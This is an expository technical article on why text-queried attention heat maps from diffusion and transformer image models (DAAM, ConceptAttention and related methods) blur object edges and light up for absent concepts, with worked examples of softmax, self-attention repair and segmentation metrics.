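# Failure modes of open-vocabulary attention maps: blurred object boundaries and forced selection when the queried concept is absent

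## How a text query becomes a heat map over an image

An open-vocabulary attention map is a heat map that shows where the internal features of an image model match a word. "Open-vocabulary" means that any word can serve as the query, not only the classes fixed in training. Researchers compute the map from values the model already produces when it generates or encodes an image, without training the model to draw such maps. They use the map to cut objects out of pictures and as evidence about what the model has learned. The wider term "concept map" covers any heat map that scores each part of an image by how well it matches a text query.

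When a photo of a cat sitting on grass is queried for "cat", the map is usually bright over both the cat and a strip of grass around it. This strip is the halo, the band outside an object's true edge that a concept map also shades. If the query is "dog", it names an absent concept, one that the image does not depict. The map should then stay dark, but it usually lights up over the cat, the most dog-like thing in the image. If the user offers "dog" and "grass" together, the cat's part of the image goes to "dog". This is forced selection, in which an image region is assigned to the best-matching query on offer even though none of the queries matches it.

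Newer models still have the edge problem. In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) list hollow interiors and concepts bleeding across edges as the typical faults of current maps. They argue that the model holds better information than its maps show, and that much of the loss happens in the read-out, the steps that turn the model's internal numbers into the finished mask.

### Patches, vectors and match scores

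These models divide an image into a grid of patches, and a patch is the smallest area that gets its own score. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) examines an image classifier with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For FLUX, a text-to-image model, Chakraborty and colleagues resize every picture to 1024 by 1024 pixels and read scores on a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 patches. On the large street photos of the Cityscapes dataset, each of those patches covers about 32 by 16 of the original pixels, and some thin kinds of object are no wider than one patch.

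For each patch, the model computes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and some of its surroundings. In the FLUX setup, each vector has 3,072 entries. A text encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, called its embedding. After further learned conversions, the model can compare the patch and token vectors directly.

The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose vectors had only two entries, with (2, 1) for a patch of cat fur and (0, 1) for a patch of grass. If "cat" has the vector (3, 1), the fur scores 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 and the grass scores 1. If "dog" has the vector (2, 1), the fur scores 5 and the grass scores 1 again. The fur is a worse match for "dog" than for "cat", but it is still the best match for "dog" in the picture.

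### Attention

Attention is the operation by which these models move information between vectors, and it runs on dot products. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it its standard form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each vector that receives information has a query, and the queries form the rows of the matrix Q. Each vector that can provide information has a key, used for matching, and a value, the content it passes on. These form the rows of K and V. The superscript T transposes K, so QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large (if the entries are independent with variance 1, the product has variance d), and training barely changes softmax's output when its inputs are very large, so the formula divides by √d, where d is the length of a query or key vector. Softmax turns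 each row of the table into weights, and the output for each query is the weighted sum of the values. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, with different learned conversions, and each parallel copy is called a head.

"Query" has two meanings here. The text query is the word a user types. In the attention layers of Stable Diffusion that connect text to image, the query vectors in Q come from the image patches, while the word supplies a key and a value.

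Softmax turns a list of scores x₁, x₂, … into positive shares that sum to one. Share i is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exp(xⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between the scores matter, so −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same three shares, and three poor matches can't be distinguished from a list with a good match at the top.

A table of patches against words has two directions in which softmax can run. Across patches, each word has a total of one to spread over the image. Across words, each patch has a total of one to spread over the words. The toy scores from above, without the √d, come out like this:

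| | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Fur patch, raw score | 7 | 5 |
| Grass patch, raw score | 1 | 1 |
| Fur patch, softmax across patches | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Grass patch, softmax across patches | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Fur patch, softmax across words | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Grass patch, softmax across words | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Normalizing the scores across patches puts 98% of the weight for "dog" on the cat. Normalizing them across words gives "dog" 12% of the weight on the cat's fur and 50% on the grass, where "dog" and "cat" match equally well. The same raw scores therefore produce one "dog" map that is brighter on the cat and another that is brighter on the grass.

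A cross-attention map shows the attention weights between text tokens and image patches. An output-space map is made by comparing the vectors that the attention layer outputs after the weighted sum. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) introduced output-space maps, applying the softmax across words, and compared them with cross-attention maps from the same model, where the softmax was applied across patches.

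### Three families of model

A U-Net diffusion model, such as the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Its network shrinks the image representation to coarser grids and then enlarges it again, and cross-attention layers along the way bring in the text prompt.

A multi-modal diffusion transformer, such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, also works by removing noise, but it processes text tokens and image patches in one joint attention operation. The text vectors therefore change from layer to layer along with the image vectors, whereas a U-Net uses the text encoder's original prompt embeddings at every layer.

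CLIP is a non-generative model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. This training compares whole images with whole texts, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Diffusion Model is Secretly a Training-free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmenter* that CLIP therefore loses much of the information about the location and shape of objects.

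### From raw scores to a picture

A diffusion model produces many small grids of weights for each word, because it has many attention layers, each with several heads, and runs them all at every denoising step. A heat-map method must first combine these grids. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAAM, a method for Stable Diffusion that adds up the grids over all heads, layers and steps. Wang and colleagues use a weighted average of four grid sizes, from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64, and give 80% of the weight to the two coarsest because those are most strongly linked to the word. Helbling and colleagues average over the last 10 of 18 layers.

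The grid then has to grow to the size of the image. Interpolation fills in the pixels between patch centres with smoothly changing values, so a map of a few hundred scores can look as if it had one for every pixel. (DAAM enlarges first and adds afterwards, as its grids differ in size.)

Many pipelines also rescale the scores. Min-max rescaling, which Wang and colleagues apply, sets the lowest score in the map to 0 and the highest to 1. A map with raw scores from 0.010 to 0.012 then has the same contrast as one with raw scores from 0.1 to 0.9.

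Turning a soft map into a mask with a definite outline requires a cut-off. Chefer and colleagues keep every pixel above the map's mean, as do Helbling and colleagues when they test a single object. Tang and colleagues keep every pixel that reaches a set fraction of the map's maximum, and tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Both cut-offs depend on the map's own values, so some part of the image always passes, whatever the word. With several words, the usual rule gives each patch the label of its highest-scoring word, with no cut-off and no "none of these" option. The common remedy is to add a background concept, an extra query such as "sky" or "background" that patches outside the object can match instead.

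### Scoring a map

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the number covered by either. Suppose a cat occupies pixels 4 to 6 in a row of ten, and the predicted mask for "cat" covers pixels 3 to 7, leaving a one-pixel halo on each side. The overlap is three pixels and the union is five, so the IoU is 0.6. For the background, the prediction has five pixels, all correct, out of a true seven, so the IoU is about 0.71. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages these values over classes or images, and the average for the two classes here is about 0.66. Pixel accuracy would be 80%, but labeling every pixel as background would still score 70%, which is why papers do not rely on accuracy alone.

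Mean average precision (mAP) needs no cut-off. We rank the ten pixels from brightest to darkest. At each true cat pixel, we calculate what share of the pixels ranked so far belong to the cat, then average these shares. If the three cat pixels are the brightest, the shares are 1, 1 and 1, so the average precision is 1 even if the map has a halo. If one halo pixel ranks third, ahead of the last cat pixel, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92. The mAP is the mean of these averages over images or classes. Because it measures only how well a map ranks object pixels above the rest, a map can have a high mAP and still produce a poor mask.

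A method can score high on mAP and low on mIoU. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photos with 20 object classes, Chakraborty and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.757 and an mIoU of 0.059 for DAAM. They attribute the gap to calibration. Each word's map is informative on its own, but the scores of different words are not on a common scale, so the highest-scoring word for a patch is often the wrong one. Results from Helbling and colleagues fit this account. They ran DAAM on the same underlying model and got an mIoU of 56% on VOC images with a single class, where each map had its own cut-off, and 11% on the multi-class set, where each patch was labelled with its highest-scoring word. The two sets also contain different images, so the labelling rule may not explain the whole drop.

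### Why segmentation became the test

No ground truth exists for where a model locates a cat in an image, so researchers score its map against outlines that people have drawn around objects in thousands of photos. Tang and colleagues reason that if their maps are accurate, they should "arguably" match segmentation labels, even though the model was never trained on segmentation. Chefer and colleagues had already scored explanation maps for image classifiers this way on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images from 445 categories, and *ConceptAttention* follows their procedure. Chefer and colleagues also tested maps without outlines by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the classifier's accuracy fell.

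Outlines work as a standard for nouns, but it is unclear which pixels belong to "running", so Tang and colleagues asked human raters to judge the maps for other parts of speech by eye. The outlines can also be debatable. Helbling and colleagues point to a dog image where their map and the human annotation disagree about the area between the ears and the body.

For forced selection, the words a benchmark queries matter most. In their single-object tests, Helbling and colleagues assume the class in the image is known and query it along with a fixed set of background concepts. Tang and colleagues score only nouns for things visible in the generated image. Wang and colleagues start with a full list of classes, then use two other models to narrow it to those that seem to be in the image, so most absent classes are never queried.

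Some tests are stricter because they also query absent classes. *MAVISEG* queries only the present classes and seven background words on VOC, but it queries the full list of classes for every image on its other five benchmarks, which include Cityscapes and ADE20K, which has 150 classes. The method can then assign pixels to an absent class instead of the correct one, which lowers its score. Even on these benchmarks, every scored pixel has a correct label on the list, and the mAP covers only classes that are present. Neither kind of test measures what happens when "dog" is the only animal queried and the photo shows a cat.

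## Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps: why the edges are coarse

Earlier work on Imagen, Google's image generator, suggested that single attention heads link words to areas of the picture. In 2022, Tang and colleagues built on this idea in DAAM, which started the practice of drawing one heat map per word.

### How DAAM builds a map

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, softmax runs across the words of the prompt. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", one head at one denoising step gives a small grid of weights for "monkey", another for "hat", and so on. DAAM enlarges every "monkey" grid to the size of the image and adds them all up:

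D(x, y) = Σ F(x, y)

F is one enlarged grid, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and denoising steps. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion has 128 cross-attention heads, so it would produce 3,840 grids for each word over the 30 steps that Tang and colleagues used. They also tried leaving out some of the steps or grid sizes, and concluded that all the steps and sizes help.

The DAAM paper tested its maps on 200 generated images in which two annotators outlined the objects by hand. On the 100 images with ordinary captions, counting only 80 common object classes, DAAM reached an mIoU of 64.8% at its best cut-off. Marking the whole image as the object scored 20.4%, and Mask2Former, a model trained on human outlines of those classes, scored 84.0%. DAAM therefore finds the right object most of the time but outlines it less precisely than a trained segmenter. DAAM outperformed Mask2Former on a wider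 vocabulary, scoring 60.7% to Mask2Former's 32.5% when the test included every countable noun.

Researchers still use DAAM to study prompts. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites it for word-level attribution and offers a tool that compares the maps step by step instead of adding them up. For segmenting objects, researchers have switched to methods that correct the cross-attention map with a second kind of attention, and ConceptAttention's output-space maps outscored DAAM on newer transformer models.

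### Where the sharpness goes

Stable Diffusion's standard image is 512 pixels wide, but the U-Net works on a compressed version of 64 by 64 cells, which it shrinks further to 32, 16 and 8 cells a side. According to *SeeDiff* (2025), the network's 16 cross-attention layers use only these four grid sizes. Each cell in an attention map therefore covers a square 8, 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide.

An object's edge rarely follows the border between two cells. Suppose a cell of the 16 by 16 grid is half cat and half grass. The cell has a single score, so the mask either runs 16 pixels into the grass if the score passes the cut-off or loses 16 pixels of cat if it doesn't.

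Enlarging the grid also blurs edges, though it adds less error than the cells that straddle an edge. If an edge lies exactly on a cell border, with a score of 1 inside and 0 outside, straight-line interpolation lowers the score evenly over the 32 pixels between the centres of the two cells. A cut-off at 0.4 then puts the outline 3.2 pixels outside the true edge, or 6.4 pixels on the 8 by 8 grid. DAAM interpolates along a curve, which changes these figures only slightly.

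The finer grids don't solve these two problems, because they match the word badly. In *FA-Seg*, Che and Nguyen (2025) examined the four sizes separately and found that the 8 by 8 maps were coarse but in the right place, while the 16 by 16 maps showed position and shape better. The 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 maps were noisy and hard to interpret. Che and Nguyen link this to earlier findings that the high-resolution layers deal more with surface features such as colour and style. The table gives the mIoU they measured on PASCAL VOC using only one size of cross-attention grid, after the repair described below. It also shows how much weight each grid has in FA-Seg and in DiffSegmenter, the method of Wang and colleagues.

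| Grid | Pixels per cell | mIoU with this grid alone | Weight in FA-Seg | Weight in DiffSegmenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 55.9% | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 61.2% | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 | 40.0% | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 15.2% | 0 | 0.1 |

A plain average of the four grids scored 62.0%, barely better than the 16 by 16 grid alone, and the weighted average scored 64.0%. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *iSeg*, found the same order with another version of Stable Diffusion: 74.8% with the 16 by 16 grid, 56.9% with the 32 by 32 grid and 75.2% with both. (Their scores are higher partly because they told the model which classes each image contains.)

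This appears to conflict with DAAM's finding that every grid size helps. Tang and colleagues tested images the model had just generated from a known prompt, whereas Che and Nguyen fed real photos through a distilled model that needs only one step in each direction. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests which one does.

Adding up the heads also mixes good maps with bad ones. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, ranked the 128 heads by how strongly they respond to animal words and averaged only the top 30. On 100 generated animal pictures, this raised the mean IoU from 0.754 to 0.777 at a cut-off of 0.4, while the bottom 30 heads scored 0.617. The gain is small and depends on the number of heads, since using 20 or 40 gave a lower score than DAAM at that cut-off. Park and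 colleagues chose 30 using the same pictures on which they report their results, and their reference outlines came from another model, not from people.

Some of the spill may reflect a word's real effect on the rest of the image. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covers much of the shed. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed turned wooden along with the shovel. The wide map is a poor guide to the shovel's location, but it correctly shows that the adjective affects the shed. Scoring a map against object outlines still counts this spill as an error.

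### What a halo costs

Suppose the object is a disc of radius r and the mask is the same disc plus a halo of width w. The mask contains the whole object, so the overlap is the area of the object, πr², and the union is the area of the mask, π(r + w)². Hence

IoU = (r / (r + w))²

Only the ratio of halo to radius matters. A halo of 16 pixels is half a cell on the 16 by 16 grid.

| Radius of the disc | Halo of 8 pixels | Halo of 16 pixels | Halo of 32 pixels |
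|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 80 pixels | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 200 pixels | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The same 16-pixel halo lowers a large object's IoU by 14 points and a small object's by 69. A method's mIoU therefore depends heavily on the size of the objects in the test images, even if its edges are equally coarse everywhere.

IoU also doesn't distinguish a halo around an object from a hole inside it. A mask that follows the edge of the 80-pixel disc perfectly but misses 31% of its interior scores 0.69 too. A score restricted to a narrow band around the true outline would separate the two faults, but the papers on DAAM, DiffSegmenter, iSeg and FA-Seg report overlap for the whole object and no score for edges. Their evidence for sharper edges is example pictures and a rise in mIoU, but filling holes would also raise mIoU.

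### Repairing the map with self-attention

Wang and colleagues report that the raw maps have unclear object boundaries and internal holes. They repair these faults using the U-Net's self-attention layers, where image patches attend to each other and not to the text. On the 64 by 64 grid, self-attention gives a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, in which each row shows how strongly one patch attends to every other patch. Patches of the same object usually have high weights for each other, so the weights serve as affinities, a measure of which patches belong together.

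The repair is one matrix multiplication followed by min-max rescaling:

M = norm(A_self · a_cross)

Here a_cross is the word's cross-attention map written as a column of 4,096 scores, and A_self is the table of affinities. Since each row of A_self sums to one, each patch's new score is a weighted average of all the old scores, with more weight on patches similar to it.

Take four patches, two of cat and two of grass. Let each patch give a weight of 0.45 to itself and to the other patch of its kind, and 0.05 to each of the remaining two. The "cat" map starts out with a hole on the belly and a halo on the nearby grass:

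| Patch | Before | After multiplication | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's back | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Cat's belly (hole) | 0.2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Grass beside the cat (halo) | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Grass further away | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0 |

No cut-off could have fixed the original map, because the halo scored higher than the belly. After the repair, any cut-off between 0 and 1 works. The word's attention map only has to locate the object roughly, since the outline now comes from the affinities.

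In the ablation by Wang and colleagues, which removes parts of the method one at a time, cross-attention alone scored 61.25% on the VOC training images, with the classes in each image given. Multiplying by self-attention from all layers raised the score to 65.01%, and using only the finest self-attention grid instead raised it to 67.89%. Weighting the cross-attention grids as in the table above brought the full method to 70.49%. The finest grid gets little weight in their cross-attention map, but for self-attention it worked better alone than combined with all the other layers. Che and Nguyen also rely mainly on the finer grids for self-attention, with a weight of 0.5 for the 32 by 32 grid and 0.3 for the 64 by 64 grid.

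The repair matters even more in FA-Seg. Without it, mIoU drops from 64.0% to 39.6% on VOC, from 36.2% to 21.3% on COCO Object and from 31.3% to 25.3% on PASCAL Context. No other part of the method contributes nearly as much. The VOC drop is 24 points, against under 7 in DiffSegmenter, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. FA-Seg had to predict which classes were present, and it labels a pixel as background when its best score falls below a fixed threshold. On VOC, lowering that threshold from 0.55 to 0.40 reduces mIoU by 4 points, and raising it to 0.65 reduces mIoU by 5.

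Even a perfect repair of this kind leaves cells 8 pixels wide, because that is the finest grid the U-Net has.

### When the repair spreads an error

*Dataset Diffusion* (2023) in effect repeats this repair by raising the self-attention table to a power of up to 4 before multiplying. It also uses two thresholds. Pixels below the lower one are treated as certain background, pixels above the higher one as certain object, and those in between are left undecided.

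Sun and colleagues studied the repetition and saw three outcomes. In one photo, the map for "dog" improved with every round. In another, the map for "sheep" kept spreading beyond the sheep. In a third, the map for "dog" moved off the dog and onto a person. The average score on VOC rose for a few rounds and then fell.

They attribute the problem to the affinities. Each row of the self-attention table contains many small weights for patches unrelated to the object, and every round adds a little more of those patches' content. To check this, they used the human outlines to build an ideal table with weights only between patches of the same object. With that table, the map became accurate after one round and stayed accurate.

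The same happens in the four-patch example, where the gap between cat and grass shrinks by a fifth each round, from 0.16 after the first to 0.128 after the second. Rescaling hides the loss because it stretches the remaining gap to full contrast. In a real image with thousands of patches, differences between strongly linked regions disappear first, so the remaining contrast depends more and more on how regions are linked and less on the word. If a sheep has stronger links to the meadow than the meadow has to the sky, the "sheep" map will eventually cover both the sheep and the meadow.

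iSeg's remedy is to weaken the weak links before multiplying. It replaces each affinity A with A + λ(1 + log A), where λ is a small constant. At λ = 0.01, an affinity of 0.3 loses only 0.002, while an affinity of 0.01 would lose 0.036, more than it has. With this correction the score rose from 71.0% after one round to 75.2% after ten, then slipped to 74.9% after twelve. With λ set to zero it was 69.1%. Sun and colleagues also compared the corrected, repeated repair with the usual single multiplication, and the VOC score went from 68.2% to 72.0%. The rest of the way to 75.2% came from giving the class names more weight in the prompt.

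The correction can't recover an object that the first map missed entirely. An object 20 pixels across fills about a tenth of a cell on the 8 by 8 grid and 39% of one on the 16 by 16 grid, which together carry most of the weight. Wang and colleagues list the disappearance of small objects as a limitation, and Che and Nguyen show it among their failure cases, along with overlapping objects and adjacent categories that look similar. In the last two cases, the affinities probably link patches on opposite sides of a boundary. AnchorDiff, a later method, spreads scores from a single point instead of from the whole map.

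### The start token and words that match nothing

Stable Diffusion's text encoder puts a start token, which stands for no object, in front of every prompt. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, observed that the model consistently gives this token a large share of the attention. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes more generally how attention from a patch that matches no word ends up on uninformative tokens, called attention sinks, because softmax weights have to sum to one. On this account, the start token works much like a "none of these" option, which is missing when each patch simply gets its highest-scoring label.

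DAAM uses the model's attention weights unchanged, including those for the start token. Chefer and colleagues drop the start token and apply a second softmax to the remaining tokens. They wanted the model to draw every object in the prompt, and did not measure the effect on the maps' edges. In an invented example, a cat patch gives 0.60 to the start token, 0.30 to "cat" and 0.10 to the other words, while a grass patch gives 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. The grass patch has 7% of the cat patch's score for "cat". Removing the start token and rescaling the rest to sum to one raises the scores for "cat" to 0.75 in the cat patch and 0.40 in the grass patch. The grass patch now has 53% of the cat patch's score, enough to pass DAAM's cut-off of 0.4. (A second softmax would give different numbers from this simple division.) Dropping the start token makes it easier to see which word a patch matches best, but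 it removes the information that the patch hardly matched any word.

Removing a sink inside the model differs from dropping it when drawing the map. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the strongest sink in Stable Diffusion 3 while it generated images for 553 prompts. This changed the images about six times as much as suppressing randomly chosen tokens did, but the images matched their prompts as well as before. Newer models also have sinks. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that in diffusion transformers that use a language model as their text encoder, most of the surplus attention goes to the fixed template text around the user's prompt.

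The map for an absent concept is still active despite the start token. Chefer and colleagues show a picture in which Stable Diffusion drew the cat from the prompt but left out the frog. The map for "cat" highlights the cat, while the map for "frog" highlights unrelated parts of the image. Che and Nguyen deliberately added absent classes to the query and got noisy but active maps for them too.

Maps for words that name similar things tend to overlap. Tang and colleagues generated images for pairs of nouns and found a mean overlap of 46.7% for related pairs, such as "giraffe" and "zebra", and 22.9% for unrelated pairs. Both objects appeared in 72–78% of the images with low overlap, but in only 10–36% of those with high overlap. Strong overlap therefore suggests that one of the objects may be missing, although the maps alone don't show which.

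Like DiffSegmenter, FA-Seg first uses other models to predict which classes are present. The accuracy of those predictions can affect the score more than repairing the edges does. On PASCAL Context, Che and Nguyen scored 31.3% with predicted classes and 45.1% with the true list, a gain of almost 14 points, while the self-attention repair added 6.

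## ConceptAttention: how it works and how close it comes to object edges

Every layer of FLUX works on the same 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel image, whereas the U-Net in Stable Diffusion shrinks and enlarges its grid. Relative to the image, FLUX's grid is four times as fine as the 16 by 16 grid that gets most of the weight in FA-Seg and DiffSegmenter. The finer grid isn't enough for good maps, since FLUX's own cross-attention maps score below DAAM's on the main single-object test. ConceptAttention gets better maps from the same model by comparing a different set of vectors.

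### Adding concepts without changing the image

FLUX produces cross-attention maps only for words in the prompt. The model updates the prompt's vectors at every layer, so a new word has to pass through all the layers before it has a vector to compare. If a user adds "tree" to the prompt to get a map for it, the model may draw a tree. Helbling and colleagues avoid this with concept tokens, extra text tokens that receive information from the image but pass none back.

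The user lists some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", each short enough to be a single token. T5, the text encoder that FLUX uses for prompts, gives each one a starting vector c. The method then uses the 18 FLUX layers that have separate weights for text and images. In each of these layers, the weights for prompt tokens (written Q, K and V with a subscript p) turn the concept vectors into queries, keys and values:

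q_c = Q_p c,  k_c = K_p c,  v_c = V_p c

No training is necessary, because the layer processes a concept token with the weights it already has for words. The concepts then attend to the image patches (subscript x) and to each other:

o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x, k_c]ᵀ) [v_x, v_c]

The square brackets join two lists into one, so each concept's output vector o_c is a weighted mix of the values of all patches and all concepts. Image patches and prompt tokens don't attend to the concepts, so adding concepts doesn't change the image. The rest of the layer's text branch processes o_c and adds the result to c, which gives the concept vectors for the next layer. After several layers, the vector for "cat" contains information about the cat in this image as well as the meaning of the word.

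The map comes from the dot products of the patches' output vectors with the concepts' output vectors:

map = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

ConceptAttention applies softmax across the concepts, so every patch would score 1 if the list had only one concept. A single-object query therefore also needs background concepts. The final map is the average over the last 10 of the 18 layers.

FLUX generates images, so testing it on a photo takes some preparation. Helbling and colleagues convert the photo to the compressed format in which the model works and mix in random noise ε:

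z = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is the compressed photo and t is the share of noise. ConceptAttention uses timestep 500 out of 1,000, which is roughly equal parts photo and noise.

The prompt also matters, because the image patches attend to it. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), which loosely follows the same test procedure, reports that the original ConceptAttention tests used an artificial prompt listing the concepts ("a cat, a sky" and so on). The concept words could therefore influence the patch vectors through the prompt, even though the concept tokens could not. *The Metagame* used an empty prompt for its main tests and tried the artificial one as a variation.

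### Scores on photos with one object and with several

The main test used ImageNet-Segmentation, in which most images show one central object. Helbling and colleagues shortened the class names to fit in one token, for example from "Maltese dog" to "dog", and thresholded each map at its mean value. They also tested 930 PASCAL VOC photos with a single class and 1,449 that can contain several. The table shows their results in percent. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and DINO is a vision model trained on images without labels or text.

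| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation mAP | VOC single-class mIoU | VOC single-class mAP | VOC multi-class mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (FLUX) | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 | 51.39 |
| DINO attention | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 | – |
| DAAM (SDXL) | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 88.34 | 10.97 |
| FLUX cross-attention | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 | 27.04 |

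These figures come from the paper's first version, which compares ConceptAttention with 11 other methods. The version Helbling and colleagues published at ICML 2025 compares it with 15, so the results aren't identical.

DINO's attention map takes no text query, yet it comes within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. When a photo has one central object, a method can score well by outlining whatever stands out. The test therefore measures outlining more than matching a word to an object. On the multi-class photos, where the word matters, ConceptAttention scores nearly twice as high as FLUX's cross-attention and also beats TextSpan, a CLIP-based method that scored 38.10%.

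On the single-class VOC photos, ConceptAttention leads cross-attention by almost 22 points of mIoU but only 1.1 points of mAP, so both maps are about equally good at ranking object pixels above the rest. Most of the mIoU gap therefore seems to come from where the mean, used as the cut-off, falls among each map's scores. A user who picked the cut-off by eye might see a smaller difference.

### Why the output vectors work better

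Helbling and colleagues tested which vectors to compare, with and without the softmax across concepts. The scores are mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Vectors compared | Without softmax | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (cross-attention) | 49.91 | 59.90 |
| Values | 29.81 | 29.68 |
| Outputs | 64.95 | 71.04 |

The output vectors score higher than cross-attention in both columns. Softmax adds 6 points to their score and 10 to cross-attention's. The paper's formula for cross-attention maps applies softmax across patches. But cross-attention scores 59.90 here with a softmax at each patch, the same as in the main comparison, so both kinds of map probably had the same normalization in that comparison. If so, the 11-point lead comes from the choice of vectors.

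The definition of attention suggests why outputs beat values. In a single head, the output of patch i is a weighted sum of value vectors, oᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. Its match with a concept is then

oᵢ · o_c = Σ Aᵢⱼ (vⱼ · o_c)

Leaving aside the prompt tokens, which the sum also includes, a patch's score is therefore an average of the scores the value vectors would get, weighted by how strongly the patch attends to each. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to repair Stable Diffusion's maps, but ConceptAttention's vectors are already averaged this way. The low scores for value vectors fit this account, although that test also took the concept's vector from the value space, so it changed two things at once.

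A second ablation varied what the concept tokens attend to. The mIoU was 35.72% with no attention, 34.85% when the concepts attended only to each other, 61.96% when they attended only to the image, and 71.04%, the full method's score, when they attended to both. Helbling and colleagues suggest that concepts which attend to each other move apart and become less redundant. The scores are compatible with that, but the ablation didn't measure the distance between the concept vectors.

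Deeper layers gave better maps than early ones, and combining the layers worked better than using any single layer. Scores peaked with some noise in the image, in the middle to later part of the denoising schedule, possibly because the model has learned to process noisy images. But noise destroys fine detail, so the noise level that locates the object best may not preserve the most detail at its outline.

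### Why a sharper map still misses the edge

As in Stable Diffusion, the patch grid is the first limit on how closely the map can follow object edges. Each 16-pixel patch has only one score, even if an edge runs through it.

The averaging described above adds a second source of error. Suppose the value vectors score 0.9 for "cat" on every cat patch and 0.05 on every grass patch. A grass patch next to the cat that gives 18% of its attention to cat patches and the rest to grass patches ends up with a score of 0.18×0.9 + 0.82×0.05, or about 0.2. The patch contains no cat, but its output vector contains some of the cat's content. This can also happen to patches further from the edge if they attend to the object.

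Whether such a patch becomes part of the mask depends on the cut-off. Suppose the cat covers 10% of the image with a score of 0.9, and the rest scores 0.05. The mean is 0.1×0.9 + 0.9×0.05 = 0.135, so with the mean as the cut-off, the patch at 0.2 counts as cat. Its score is far closer to the grass score than to the cat score, but it is still above the mean, which is low because most of the image is grass.

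More generally, let the object cover a share f of the image, with score h on the object and b elsewhere. The cut-off is then

mean = fh + (1 − f)b = b + f(h − b)

The cut-off is the mean score, so it lies a fraction f of the way from the background score to the object score, where f is the fraction of the image the object covers. If an edge patch's score rises in proportion to how much of the patch the object fills, then when a cat covers 10% of the image, the mask includes any patch that is more than 10% cat. When the cat covers 70%, a patch must be more than 70% cat to be included. Using the mean therefore makes the mask extend past the edges of small objects and cut off the edges of large ones.

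For straight edges that fall at random positions within 16-pixel patches, the outline shifts outward by 8(1 − 2f) pixels on average:

| Share of image covered | Cut-off when h = 0.9 and b = 0.05 | Average shift of the outline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.135 | 6.4 pixels outward |
| 30% | 0.305 | 3.2 pixels outward |
| 50% | 0.475 | none |
| 70% | 0.645 | 3.2 pixels inward |

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* applies min-max rescaling to each map before thresholding it at its mean. The rescaling doesn't change which pixels pass, because the mean is rescaled along with the scores.

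The softmax across concepts reduces this halo. Suppose that before softmax, a pure cat patch scores 4 points higher for "cat" than for "grass", and a pure grass patch scores 4 points lower. A patch that is a quarter cat then scores 2 points lower for "cat", and softmax gives "cat" only 0.12 there. Without softmax, the patch would be a quarter of the way from the pure grass score to the pure cat score. If the cat covers 10% of the image, a patch has to be about a quarter cat to exceed the mean score with softmax, compared with a tenth cat without it. This may be part of why softmax raised the mIoU, though it also changes the scores far from any edge.

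ImageNet-Segmentation is not a hard test of the halo, because its objects are large. Their size can be estimated from the published figures. If accuracy and mIoU both pool the pixels of all images and count the background as a second class, a method with accuracy a can reach an mIoU of at most a / (2 − a). It reaches that limit only if it gets equal numbers of object and background pixels right. ConceptAttention's accuracy of 83.07% gives a limit of 71.04%, which equals its reported mIoU. Correctly labelled object pixels must then make up about 41.5% of all pixels, so objects cover between 41% and 59%, depending on how many of the mislabelled pixels belong to them. At that size the mean is close to the halfway point, and the outward and inward shifts roughly cancel across the dataset. The cut-off would do more damage when the object is small, such as a bird in a large sky.

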